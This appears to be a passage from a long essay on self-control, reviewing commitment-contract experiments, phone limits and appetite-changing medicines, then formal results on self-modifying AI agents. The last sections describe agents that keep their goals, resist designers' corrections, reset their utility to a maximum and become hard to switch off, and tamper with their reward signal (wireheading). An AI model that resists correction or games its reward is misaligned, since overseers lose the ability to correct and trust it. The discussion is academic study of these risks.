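In *Financial Incentive-Based Approaches for Weight Loss*, Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 57 people with obesity to a deposit contract, a lottery with prizes for meeting weight targets, or monthly weigh-ins alone. Everyone's goal was to lose 16 pounds (7.3 kg) in 16 weeks. People with a deposit contract could stake up to $3 a day, which they lost if they missed their target, and the researchers added money if they met it.

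The deposit group lost 6.4 kg on average, compared with 1.8 kg for those who were only weighed, and nearly half of the deposit group reached the goal. Seven months after the start, and about three months after the incentives ended, the deposit group was 2.8 kg below its starting weight and the comparison group 2.0 kg, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later trial by some of the same researchers kept deposit contracts going for 32 weeks, but participants had regained nearly all the lost weight about eight months after the contracts ended.

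A possible reason, based on Hall's equation for weight loss, is that when the contract ends, the dieter no longer has the deposit to motivate her but is still hungrier than before she lost weight.

### Drivers who paid to be sober

Smokers in the Philippines could hope to recover the money they risked, but some men in *Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) gave up money with no chance of getting it back. The 229 participants pedalled cycle rickshaws in Chennai, India, and most had been drinking heavily for years. For three weeks they visited an office every evening except Sundays and took a breath test.

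Some of the men could earn 60 rupees for turning up after drinking and 120 for turning up sober. After trying this for three days, they chose whether to continue or to receive a flat payment whatever their breath test showed. The researchers asked them to choose for three different flat payments and then carried out one of the choices at random:

- With a flat payment of 90 rupees, a man who expected to be sober more than half the time would earn more by keeping the sobriety payments, so choosing them proves nothing about self-control.
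- A flat payment of 120 rupees could never leave him with less money than the sobriety payments. About half the men still chose the sobriety payments.
- With a flat payment of 150 rupees, he would give up at least 30 rupees a day even if he were sober every time, or about a tenth of his daily earnings. About a third chose the sobriety payments anyway.

Most studies have found much weaker demand for commitment than this. Schilbach cites an American experiment in which 59% of students accepted a restraint on their future work when it was free, but only 9% when it cost 25 cents.

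Some of the drivers may have wanted to look respectable in front of the researchers, but they chose three times with real money at stake, and demand, if anything, rose slightly as they learned what the choice cost them. They also predicted fairly well, though a little overconfidently, how often they would be sober with the incentives. The average participant had been drinking for more than a decade, and Schilbach suggests that this experience had taught the men about their own weakness. They were very different from the confident 17-year-old smokers in Michigan's surveys. Men with more alcohol in their blood when they chose were less likely to want the sobriety payments, so it may be best to offer a restraint before the first drink.

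The payments made the men about 13 percentage points more likely to arrive sober but had little effect on how much they drank in total, because many waited until after the breath test to drink. Reported drinking fell by only about 0.3 drinks a day, which was not statistically significant. So the men foresaw a problem, chose a remedy at some cost and responded to it, but the remedy covered only part of the day.

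Staying sober for longer still helped the men save. Those offered sobriety payments saved over 50% more at the office than men who received similar sums unconditionally, although they earned no more. Some participants couldn't withdraw their savings until the study ended, which increased saving among men without sobriety payments but not among men who had them. Schilbach's explanation is that alcohol itself makes people short-sighted, so a man who stays sober has less need for restrictions on withdrawals.

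### When a penalty is slightly too small

Unlike the drivers, whose terms the researchers had set, people on low incomes in a Philippine experiment set much of the contract themselves (John 2018, *When Commitment Fails*). The sample included 913 people, according to a blog post with the same title that John wrote under her former name, Hofmann. Those who opened the new savings account chose a goal, a date, a weekly instalment and the penalty for failing. If they fell three or more deposits behind, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty.

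The offer greatly increased average savings at the bank, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that these clients chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

A weak penalty can be worse than none. Suppose a smoker gets 10 units of enjoyment from a cigarette now and 14 units of harm later. When she is calm, she judges that smoking would leave her 4 units worse off. But her β, the weight she gives to the future at the moment of choice, is 0.5, so after dinner the harm counts as only 7. The enjoyment then outweighs the harm by 3 units, and she smokes the cigarette.

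She could sign a contract that makes her pay a penalty later if she smokes. When she is tempted, she also gives the penalty only half its weight, so it has to be more than 6 to stop her. A penalty of 7 would feel like 3.5 and keep her from smoking. A penalty of 5 would feel like 2.5, so she would smoke and pay it. She would end up 9 units worse off, compared with 4 if she had signed nothing.

Her outcome therefore depends on what she believes her β to be. The partly aware smoker in this table thinks it is 0.6. She expects the cigarette to have a net pull of 1.6. She also expects a penalty of 3 to feel like 1.8, so she thinks it will be enough to stop her from smoking.

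| What she believes | Penalty she chooses | What happens | Result, judged calmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has no present bias | None | She smokes | −4 |
| Her β is 0.6 | 3 | She smokes and pays | −7 |
| Her β is 0.5, which is correct | 7 | She doesn't smoke | 0 |

The smoker who knows something about her weakness does worse than the one who knows nothing, because she buys a restraint that fails.

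A saver could avoid this by choosing an enormous penalty, but if she might fall ill or lose her job, she has a good reason to keep it low, since she could miss her deposits through no fault of her own. Some of John's clients may have defaulted for such reasons. Still, John's results fit partial foresight better than bad luck alone. People whose answers suggested that they were both present-biased and aware of it were less likely to default and less likely to open the account in the first place. Perhaps they didn't open it because they realised that the commitment was too weak for them.

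The example may also be too pessimistic in counting a failed attempt as a pure loss. Several of Giné and colleagues' clients said they had spent less on cigarettes even though they hadn't quit, and those who failed had usually deposited much less than those who succeeded. On some evenings her craving will be weak enough for even a small penalty to stop her from smoking.

### People who accept restraints they don't need

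Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found a reason to be more cautious about treating someone's acceptance of a restraint as a sign that they foresee a lapse. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between money with no conditions and contracts that would pay the same amount only if they went at least a certain number of times. Many members chose the contracts, which made them exercise more.

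The researchers also offered contracts that paid only if a member went to the gym fewer than a set number of times. Someone who struggles to go has no use for such a contract, yet about half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Many of them probably misunderstood the offer, chose more or less at random, or felt they ought to say yes to a plan, though a few may have worried about exercising too much.

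Whether a member accepted a contract also had little to do with how present-biased she was, or thought she was. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their self-control problems, fewer of them wanted the contracts. The information should have increased demand if people wanted commitment mainly because they knew their own weaknesses, but the drop makes sense if better-informed members realised that the contracts might fail.

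These results make take-up rates a poor measure of how many people foresee their lapses. They weaken Schilbach's findings less than most others, because his participants had tried the payments first, and those who expected to be sober more often were more likely to choose them. But he never offered anyone a payment for arriving drunk, so we don't know how many would have accepted that too.

### How well smokers know their own choices

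If partial self-knowledge leads people to choose bad contracts, measuring self-knowledge directly would help. Soutschek, Bulley and Wittekind (2022) measured it in 37 smokers and 38 non-smokers in Munich, using money instead of cigarettes, in *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals*.

Participants first chose between a smaller sum immediately and €5 later, and rated their confidence in each choice. A person with good insight should be most confident when one option is worth much more to her than the other. Smokers' confidence followed this pattern less closely than non-smokers' did. Smokers also overstated their patience by more. When asked how much €5 in the future was worth to them today, they gave figures about €1.10 higher on average than their choices implied, compared with about €0.30 higher for non-smokers.

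The researchers then offered choices in which people could change their minds. For example, a participant could commit to receiving €5 in 68 days, or wait 28 days and then choose between €3 at once and €5 after another 40 days. Soutschek and colleagues assumed that a sum *A* available after *D* days is worth

*A* / (1 + *kD*)

to a person, where *k* measures her impatience. If *k* is 0.02, the €5 is worth €2.12 to her today and the €3 is worth €1.92, so she prefers to wait for the €5. After 28 days, the €5 will be worth €2.78 and the €3 will be worth its full value, so she will take the €3. If she wants to be sure of getting the €5, she has to commit now.

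Smokers committed about as often as non-smokers overall (37% vs. 32% of the time). But non-smokers committed more often when they were at greater risk of changing their minds, while smokers' choices were not clearly related to that risk. Across both groups, people with better insight were more likely to commit when they needed to, though the correlation was modest (0.36).

This supports the idea that smokers have trouble with the third step partly because they are poor at the second. But the evidence is thin. The difference in how the groups responded to risk was barely significant, and the researchers calculated each person's risk of changing her mind from her earlier choices rather than observing whether she did. Smokers weren't deprived of cigarettes, so the study provides little evidence about craving, and a correlation can't show that poor insight makes people commit badly. A smoker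 may also know herself much better with cigarettes than with small sums of money.

### Limits on a phone

Self-control problems also occur without a drug or an inherited taste for food. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 Americans who installed an app that recorded their smartphone use, and let some of them set daily time limits on other apps. No money was at stake, and raising a limit took effect only the next day. Over about 12 weeks, people with access to the limits used social media and similar apps for 22 fewer minutes a day, a 16% reduction.

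Another group could earn $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks. They used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day during that period, and for 19 fewer minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, so part of the change persisted as a habit. Participants predicted their future use quite well but tended to underestimate it by a few minutes a day. Using a model of present bias and habit, the economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model, whereas the experiment measured the effect of the limits directly.

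The phone limits avoid the problem that John found. Someone who sets too generous a limit spends longer on Instagram than she wanted to, but she pays no penalty, so partial self-knowledge does her little harm. The limits are also far easier to enforce than a ban on cigarettes, because the phone itself can block the app. The woman in the go-go bar was surrounded by people offering her cigarettes.

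A smoker who knows exactly how biased she is still needs a strong enough penalty. If the bank in the smoking example allowed no penalty above 5, she would see that the contract would fail and refuse to sign it. She would then smoke and end up at −4, just like the smoker who thinks she has no problem. Self-knowledge helps her only if she is right about the size of her bias and can get a penalty above 6. The alternative is to weaken the temptation. If a medicine, for example, reduced the pleasure of the cigarette from 10 to 6, all three smokers would refuse the cigarette without a contract. This includes the one who had misjudged herself, provided that she agreed to take the medicine.

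## Trials of medicines that change the appetite itself

Taking a medicine to lose a craving is probably the closest people come to changing their own desires on purpose. A patient with a prescription can act on her wish for a different desire, which Frankfurt's physician could not. Trials of these medicines test the last two of the four steps, choosing a remedy and carrying it out. They can also show how much an appetite matters on its own, because a drug can change what a patient wants without teaching her anything.

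### Children born without leptin

Leptin normally falls when a person fasts, and appetite rises in response, as *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* explains. A few children are born unable to make working leptin, so their brains respond as though they were starving, however fat they are. *Hypothalamic obesity* describes their intense drive to eat, weak sense of fullness and great pleasure in food. According to *Management of Childhood Obesity*, these patients have not responded to weight-loss programmes or psychotherapy.

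In the late 1990s Sadaf Farooqi, Stephen O'Rahilly and colleagues began giving such children daily leptin injections. Before and during treatment, they let the children eat as much as they liked from a very large test meal. The child who responded most ate about 1,200 calories before treatment and about 190 during it. The first patient, a nine-year-old girl, lost about 16 kg of fat in a year. *Severe Early-Onset Obesity Due to Bioinactive Leptin Caused by a p.N103K Mutation* reports a similarly rapid change in a nine-year-old girl and her six-year-old brother, whose bodies made a form of leptin that didn't work.

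The six-year-old learned nothing about calories from the leptin injections and is unlikely to have acquired much willpower in a few weeks. In 2007 Farooqi and colleagues scanned the brains of two older patients before and after seven days of leptin. After treatment, pictures of food appealed to them less and a meal satisfied them more. A week was too short for them to lose much weight, so the change in appetite came before any substantial weight loss.

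These children's cases are good evidence that a drive can change while knowledge stays the same, but they show little about self-control because parents and doctors chose and administered the treatment.

Most people with obesity already have plenty of leptin, and in a 1999 trial by Steven Heymsfield and colleagues, extra leptin produced only small and variable weight loss. Replacing lost leptin seems to have a larger effect. In *Leptin alters energy intake and fat mass but not energy expenditure*, 13 lean adults ate about 17% less after a 72-hour fast if they had received leptin rather than a placebo during it. This supports the idea that falling leptin causes some of the hunger people feel after dieting, though a three-day fast is much harsher than most diets.

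### How semaglutide reduces eating

The small intestine releases the hormone GLP-1 (glucagon-like peptide 1) after a meal, and some brain cells also make it. It helps control blood sugar and makes people feel full. The natural hormone breaks down within minutes, but semaglutide, a drug that imitates it, lasts long enough for patients to inject it once a week. A newer drug, tirzepatide, imitates both GLP-1 and a second gut hormone.

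GLP-1 drugs can slow stomach emptying, but much of their effect on appetite comes from acting on the brain. Ortiz-Martínez (2026), in *Food Noise in Obesity*, describes effects on the hypothalamus and hindbrain, which help regulate hunger, and on areas involved in reward. In a 2021 trial by Martin Friedrichsen and colleagues, 72 adults with obesity received semaglutide or a placebo for 20 weeks and then ate as much lunch as they liked. The semaglutide group ate 35% fewer calories and reported fewer cravings and better control over their eating.

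### Weight loss, and what happens when people stop

In STEP 1, the main trial of semaglutide for obesity, 1,961 adults received weekly injections of the drug or a placebo for 68 weeks, along with advice on diet and exercise. John Wilding and colleagues reported in 2021 that the semaglutide group lost 14.9% of their weight on average and the placebo group 2.4%. Both groups had the same advice, so they should have known about equally well what they ought to eat.

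A second trial, STEP 4, tested what happens when the drug is taken away. Domenica Rubino and colleagues gave everyone semaglutide for 20 weeks, and people lost about 10.6% of their weight. They then randomly switched a third of the 803 remaining participants to a placebo without telling them. Over the next 48 weeks, people who stayed on semaglutide lost another 7.9%, while those who switched gained 6.9%. This second group had already lost weight and still received advice, but that was not enough to prevent them from regaining it once their appetite returned.

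Two groups of researchers have pooled the trials that followed people after they stopped. Budini, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, fitted a curve to six trials with 3,236 participants. The percentage of lost weight that people had regained after *t* weeks was

*R* = 75.3 × (1 − e^(−0.0302*t*)).

Regain is fast at first and then slows, reaching 60% of the lost weight after a year and levelling off at about 75%. West, Scragg and colleagues included more studies in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (2026) and assumed that people regain weight at a steady rate. They estimated a regain of 0.8 kg a month for semaglutide and tirzepatide. The table applies both estimates to someone who has lost 14.7 kg, the average loss on these two drugs in West and colleagues' data.

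| Time since stopping | Regained, on Budini and colleagues' curve | Regained, on West and colleagues' line |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 kg | 5.0 kg |
| 1 year | 8.8 kg | 9.9 kg |
| 18 months | 10.0 kg | All of it |

The estimates are close for the first year, when there are data. They diverge later because the two groups extrapolated from the data using different curves, so nobody yet knows whether people typically keep off a quarter of the weight they lost or regain all of it.

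West and colleagues also found that people regained weight faster after stopping medicines than after diet and exercise programmes, even when they had lost the same amount. The comparison is indirect because the medicines and programmes were tested in different trials. West and colleagues suggest that people in a programme learn skills they can keep using, while a drug makes such skills less necessary. Another explanation, based on Hall's equation, is that a patient who stops semaglutide loses the drug's restraint but keeps the extra hunger caused by losing weight. Behavioural support after people stopped the drug did not noticeably slow the regain.

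In ordinary use, about half of patients stop taking GLP-1 drugs within a year. Budini and colleagues think this is likely due to side effects and limited access through insurers and national guidelines. British treatment guidance, for example, recommends semaglutide for weight loss for at most two years. Stopping is therefore not always a sign of weak self-control, since some patients may stop because their insurer won't pay.

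Predicting that they will regain weight can also put people off starting treatment. West and colleagues cite a survey in which 45% of American adults were interested in taking a GLP-1 drug for their weight, but only 14% were still interested after learning that people regain weight when they stop. Foresight led those who lost interest to turn down a remedy that would probably have worked for as long as they took it, though some may sensibly have decided that they didn't want an expensive drug for life.

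### Measuring "food noise"

Patients on these drugs often say that their constant thoughts about food, which they call "food noise", have faded. These reports interest philosophers of self-control as well as doctors, because they suggest that the patients have less temptation to resist.

The evidence that these medicines reduce appetite is better than the evidence that they reduce food noise, or persistent thoughts about food. Ortiz-Martínez reports that randomised trials have shown reductions in appetite, cravings and reactions to the sight of food. Direct evidence on food noise comes mostly from asking patients once, or asking them to remember how they felt before treatment. People who have just lost 15 kg may remember their old hunger as worse than it was.

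Researchers have published two questionnaires for measuring food noise. The shorter has five questions, including how much time a person spends thinking about food and how much these thoughts distract her, and gives a score from 0 to 20. Researchers have not agreed what score on either questionnaire indicates a problem, or established how large a change a patient would notice. In an Italian study of 1,087 adults, scores on the five-question version correlated at 0.83 with scores for preoccupation with food, an older concept in psychology. The new questionnaire may therefore measure much the same thing under a more popular name.

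*GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists and Weight Loss* describes stronger evidence from a crossover study that compared semaglutide with a placebo. People's answers about how often they had thought about food were among those that changed most. So the effect patients describe is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Drinking less without trying to

GLP-1 drugs may also weaken the appetite for alcohol. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave either low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults who were not seeking treatment or trying to cut down. After about eight weeks, the researchers offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by delaying their first drink for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as much as they wanted, within a safety limit.

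The semaglutide group drank less in those two hours, but they were no more likely to refuse the drink altogether and did not wait any longer for the money. At home, they had less craving and drank less on the days they drank, but did not drink on fewer days. The drug seems to have made people want to stop sooner once they had started, but to have done little to help them hold off from drinking. They drank less on each occasion without having resolved to do so. The sample was small, and only 25 people provided complete data on how much they drank in the laboratory, partly because some chose not to drink.

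A larger trial recruited people who did want help. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, studied 108 patients in Copenhagen who had both alcohol use disorder and obesity. For 26 weeks they received semaglutide at the full weight-loss dose or a placebo, and everyone could attend up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. At the start, both groups drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. By the end, this fell to about five days with semaglutide and nine with the placebo. After adjusting for initial drinking, the researchers estimated that semaglutide reduced the share of heavy drinking days by 13.7 percentage points more than the placebo did, or about four days a month.

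A blood test gives some reason to trust this result. Phosphatidylethanol, which forms in the blood when a person drinks, fell by about half in the semaglutide group. It didn't change on average in the placebo group, although those patients reported drinking almost half as much alcohol as before. Some of them may have reported what they hoped was true, in which case the drug's real advantage could be larger than the self-reports suggest.

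The trial had other limitations. Nausea affected 57% of the semaglutide group and 7% of the placebo group, so many patients could probably guess which injection they were getting. Five people left the placebo group because they had obtained a prescription for semaglutide. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody measured how much patients drank after the trial ended, so we don't know whether heavy drinking returns, as weight does.

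The evidence from other trials is mixed. An earlier study by the Copenhagen group tested exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, and found no overall effect on heavy drinking. Only 58 of its 127 patients completed it, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. CU Anschutz announced in *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) that semaglutide tablets had reduced heavy drinking days in a Colorado trial. Hedrih (2026), in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, describes what appears to be the same trial and reports that it missed its main target because participants didn't drink less often. As in Hendershot and colleagues' study, the drug seems to have affected how much people drank more than whether they drank.

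### Replacing heroin with a slower opioid

Doctors have long treated heroin addiction effectively with methadone and buprenorphine, which act on the same receptors as heroin but more slowly and for longer. A steady dose prevents withdrawal and reduces craving without producing much of a high. These medicines mostly satisfy the desire for opioids in a safer way rather than removing it. In the laboratory experiments, patients on buprenorphine would still give up a good deal of money for an extra dose.

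In a Swedish trial that Johan Kakko and colleagues published in 2003, 40 people addicted to heroin received the same counselling. Half also took buprenorphine for a year, while the other half took it in decreasing doses for six days and then took a placebo. After a year, 15 of the 20 on buprenorphine were still in treatment and none had died. Nobody in the placebo group was still in treatment, and four had died.

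Much larger studies have compared death rates in and out of treatment. In 2017, Luis Sordo and colleagues pooled 19 of them, which covered more than 120,000 people on methadone and nearly 16,000 on buprenorphine.

| Deaths per 1,000 people per year | During treatment | Out of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Methadone | 11.3 | 36.1 |
| Buprenorphine | 4.3 | 9.5 |

These studies did not assign people to treatment at random, and someone who leaves a clinic may already be relapsing, so the medicines may not account for the whole difference. The two rows also can't show which medicine is safer, because different groups of people took them. But together with the Swedish trial, the figures are strong evidence that these medicines save lives, mainly while people are taking them.

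### Medicines that punish or block

Disulfiram doesn't change the appetite for alcohol. It stops the body from breaking down alcohol completely, so a person who drinks while taking it soon becomes flushed and sick. This makes it a commitment device, whereas wanting semaglutide doesn't show that a person distrusts her later choices.

Disulfiram can keep working for up to two weeks after the last tablet, so a man who wants a drink tonight can't make it safe by skipping this morning's dose. This should help someone who makes good plans and breaks them on impulse, but he has to keep taking the tablets. In a 1986 trial, Richard Fuller and colleagues assigned 605 American men to a full dose, a dose too small to work, or no disulfiram. The full dose did not significantly increase the number who stayed sober for the whole year, but among those who drank, men on the full dose reported fewer drinking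 days. Only about a fifth of the men in the trial took their treatment as prescribed.

This design may be unfair to disulfiram. Men on the ineffective dose are just as afraid of getting sick as men on the full dose, so comparing the two groups can't measure the effect of that fear. In 2014 Marilyn Skinner and colleagues pooled later trials and found that disulfiram did better than other treatments when patients knew what they were taking, especially if somebody watched them swallow it. Supervision matters because disulfiram leaves patients wanting to drink, which gives them a reason to stop taking the tablets. A medicine that reduces the craving also makes patients less likely to quit the medicine for that reason.

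A long-acting injection deals with the same problem by letting the patient decide less often. Suppose she has a 95% chance of taking each dose. Her chance of getting through four weeks without missing one is 24% with daily tablets, 81% with weekly injections and 95% with a monthly injection. After a monthly injection, changing her mind has no effect until the next one is due.

Naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors so that heroin has little effect, can be given as a monthly injection. In 2011 Evgeny Krupitsky and colleagues reported a trial of these injections with 250 patients in Russia. The typical patient on naltrexone was abstinent for 90% of the weeks counted, compared with 35% on placebo. Long-acting naltrexone seems to have a much smaller effect on drinking. Klausen and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of about 1.2 fewer heavy drinking days a month.

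Patients must be free of opioids for about a week before they start naltrexone injections, or the drug will cause severe withdrawal. When Joshua Lee and colleagues compared monthly naltrexone with daily buprenorphine in 570 Americans, 28% of those assigned to naltrexone never started it, compared with 6% of those assigned to buprenorphine. This made relapse more common in the naltrexone group overall, although the two medicines worked about equally well in patients who started them. Long-acting buprenorphine avoids much of this difficulty. In a 2018 trial by Michelle Lofwall and colleagues, weekly and then monthly buprenorphine injections worked at least as well as daily doses.

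### Whether changing an appetite counts as controlling it

One could read these results as refuting the claim that people *cannot* override their appetites. Most participants in STEP 1 had tried to lose weight before, and on semaglutide they succeeded.

But they succeeded while semaglutide was making them less hungry, and nothing in the trial suggests that it made them better at refusing food at a given level of hunger. Hendershot and colleagues' participants drank less but were no better at waiting. A patient's success on the drug therefore doesn't show whether she could have overridden her earlier appetite. Evidence against the claim that people cannot resist an appetite has to come from people who refuse something they still want, such as Hart's participants, who turned down cocaine for $20, or patients who tested clean for vouchers. For children without leptin, the claim may be close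 to true.

The trials suggest that someone who can't control an appetite by resisting it may still be able to control it by weakening it. A person who expects to give in to her appetite can take a medicine that reduces it. She needs only enough judgement to take an injection once a week, at a time when she isn't tempted to eat.

She also needs somebody to have invented the injection. A dieter in 1990 could have had the same foresight but had no such drug to take. American regulators approved semaglutide for obesity only in 2021, after decades of research by other people, and her foresight contributed only the decision to use their work. She could not have predicted in much detail how the drug would change her desires. Medicines that change what people want have surprised some patients unpleasantly, including the Parkinson's patients who began gambling after taking medicine for a tremor.

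Deciding to stop a medicine is also a form of self-modification, because it brings the old appetite back. Such decisions may be the closest evidence from humans for the conclusion of the argument from addiction, that an agent that can foresee the effects of changing itself may still change itself badly. A patient who gives up semaglutide because of nausea may foresee that her hunger will return and judge that stopping is still best, all things considered. A heroin user who skips his naltrexone injection so that he can use again next week may also know what will happen to his cravings, but think, even as he misses the appointment, that he is making a mistake. Trial researchers record how many patients stop and sometimes ask them why, but seldom ask what they expected to want afterwards or whether they thought stopping was right.

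## Formal results on agents that can modify themselves

Researchers can't easily find out what a man who skips his naltrexone injection foresaw or thought best, but in a mathematical model they specify what the agent knows, what it wants and how it chooses. Computer scientists and philosophers have used such models to work out whether an artificial agent that could rewrite its own goals would do so. Their results bear directly on the last line of the argument from addiction. The results mostly concern the third of the four steps, choosing a remedy, because once these agents choose a change, it happens without further effort.

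### Why an agent would keep its goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from change. In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines a malicious arsonist suggesting to an agent that loves books that it adopt the goal of burning them. The agent has to judge this suggestion by its current goals, which make a future spent burning books terrible, so it will refuse. It will also guard against accidents that might give it that goal.

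Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. He calls this "goal-content integrity" and applies it only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Someone who runs only to stay healthy, for example, can happily give up running when she hurts her knee.

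Bostrom also objects to Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so helps most of them get what they want. The argument leaves out weakness of will, because its agent keeps its goals after working out that it should and has no craving to act against them.

Omohundro allows three exceptions:

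- A utility function might refer to itself. If an agent wants the utility function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible, the best thing it can do is change what is stored. Omohundro thinks nobody is likely to build such a system.
- Storing a complicated utility function might be expensive. An agent could then delete the parts it never expects to use.
- Other agents might be able to see what it wants. By giving itself a real desire for revenge, even costly revenge, an agent can deter others from attacking it. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

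Bostrom adds that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Such a goal is close to Frankfurt's second-order volitions, and Bostrom thinks people may have a similar goal when they decide to have a child.

In all these cases the agent changes its goals because its present preferences favour the change, so none of them shows an agent changing itself badly. The desire for revenge could still turn out badly, because if somebody attacks anyway, the agent will accept losses to take revenge that it would once have thought pointless. But adopting the desire may have been a reasonable risk at the time.

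### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) challenges the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational, in the relevant sense, if it has a goal and fails to take the means to achieve it. Suppose an agent abandons a goal on Monday and does nothing towards it on Tuesday. It no longer has the goal on Tuesday, so there seems to be no time at which it has a goal and fails to pursue it. Southan, Ward and Semler claim only that abandoning a goal would not be irrational, and don't predict that AI systems will do so.

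In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one reader replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The reader argued that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing to do something necessary to make it blue.

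This reply seems right if Marian wants a blue wall, but it works less well if she only wants to satisfy whatever goals she has at the time. Another reader pointed out that an agent who wanted only that would have a reason to switch immediately to goals that are very easy to achieve. So whether an agent keeps its goals depends on whether it judges the future by its present goals or by the ones it will have then, and a model can specify exactly which it uses.

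### Three ways to judge a change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can modify itself. At each step the agent acts in the world and picks the utility function it will have at the next step. In another version, it picks its next policy, the rule for what it does in every situation. In both versions it can keep what it has or change it in any way. Each step gives the agent a utility between 0 and 1, and it discounts later steps by a factor γ per step, so its expected total is at most 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, this maximum is 10.

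Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and for winning. The agent discovers a bug that lets it reset its utility function to 1, whatever happens on the board, by typing a command. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future.

A *hedonistic* agent judges each moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. If *h*ₜ is everything that has happened up to and including step *t*, it maximises the expected value of

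*u*ₜ₊₁(*h*ₜ) + γ*u*ₜ₊₂(*h*ₜ₊₁) + γ²*u*ₜ₊₃(*h*ₜ₊₂) + …

The other two agents judge the whole future by the utility function they have now:

*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ) + γ*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₁) + γ²*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₂) + …

An *ignorant* agent assumes that it will keep choosing as it does today even after it has changed itself, while a *realistic* agent correctly predicts that its changed self will choose differently.

Suppose the chess player earns an average of 0.6 per step while it is trying to win. If it resets its utility function, it stops caring about chess and earns only 0.1 per step from the next step on. With γ at 0.9, these illustrative numbers give the following values.

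| Agent | Value it expects if it keeps its goal | Value it expects if it resets its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Resets |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic agent. Changing its utility function to one that always returns 1 is always among this agent's best options, because the change gives it the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ). After the change, its actions can be arbitrarily bad. In the worst case, it acts only to survive and keep receiving its perfect score, and might be hard to switch off.

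According to Theorem 15, the ignorant agent is indifferent between a harmless change to itself and a ruinous one, because it expects to behave the same way after both. It may therefore damage itself by accident, much as a Mars rover might drive into a rock and break its computer. This is a failure of self-prediction, the second of the four steps.

Theorem 16 shows that only the realistic agent is safe. Suppose it is choosing its next policy and one candidate would act worse than the present policy, by the agent's present standards, in some situation that it might actually reach. The agent foresees this and counts the loss, so the candidate scores lower than simply staying the same, and the agent rejects it. Its successor is therefore just as good at choosing, and will reject bad successors for the same reason, and so on indefinitely. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting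 its code to run faster. (Tětek and colleagues, whose work on imperfect agents comes below, later corrected a detail. The result holds with probability 1, and not in literally every case.)

Everitt and colleagues concede that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological". They define an agent that does whatever is best by its original goals, taking its own future behaviour into account, and show that it does well by those goals. The theorem is useful mainly because it makes the conditions explicit. Within this model, the conclusion of the argument from addiction is false of any agent that foresees the effects of a change, judges them by its present goals and always chooses the best option. An agent that changes itself badly must fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

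"Safe" also means safe for the agent's original goals, which may be bad. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function. If they meant it to learn better goals over time, it may turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, since exploring usually lowers the utility it expects.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is a later attempt to construct goals that lead an agent to accept correction. It also provides an exact test for whether a goal gives an agent a reason to change that goal. The test measures, by the present goal, the value of continuing with a different goal, and caps it at the value of keeping the present one. If the cap changes which actions are best, the agent had an incentive to tamper with its goal. In Shulman's case, the agent's future might be worth 6 by its present goal if it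 stays as it is, and 8 if it acquires a taste for revenge and others leave it alone. Capping the 8 at 6 removes the advantage of changing, so by this test the present goal encourages tampering.

### Tampering with the score

Theorem 16 doesn't rule out another way for a realistic agent to cheat. The chess player's utility function is the reward it receives, so it can keep that function unchanged while rewriting the chess program to send high rewards for lost games. Everitt and colleagues point this out. They prove only that the agent won't change how it evaluates what it perceives, so it might still change what it perceives.

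Computer scientists call direct stimulation of one's own reward signal "wireheading", after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a button constantly and refused food and sex. In his talk, Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. He compares this to the rats' behaviour and to "the alcoholic taking a drink". A robot whose goal is to win actual games of chess has no reason to change the register.

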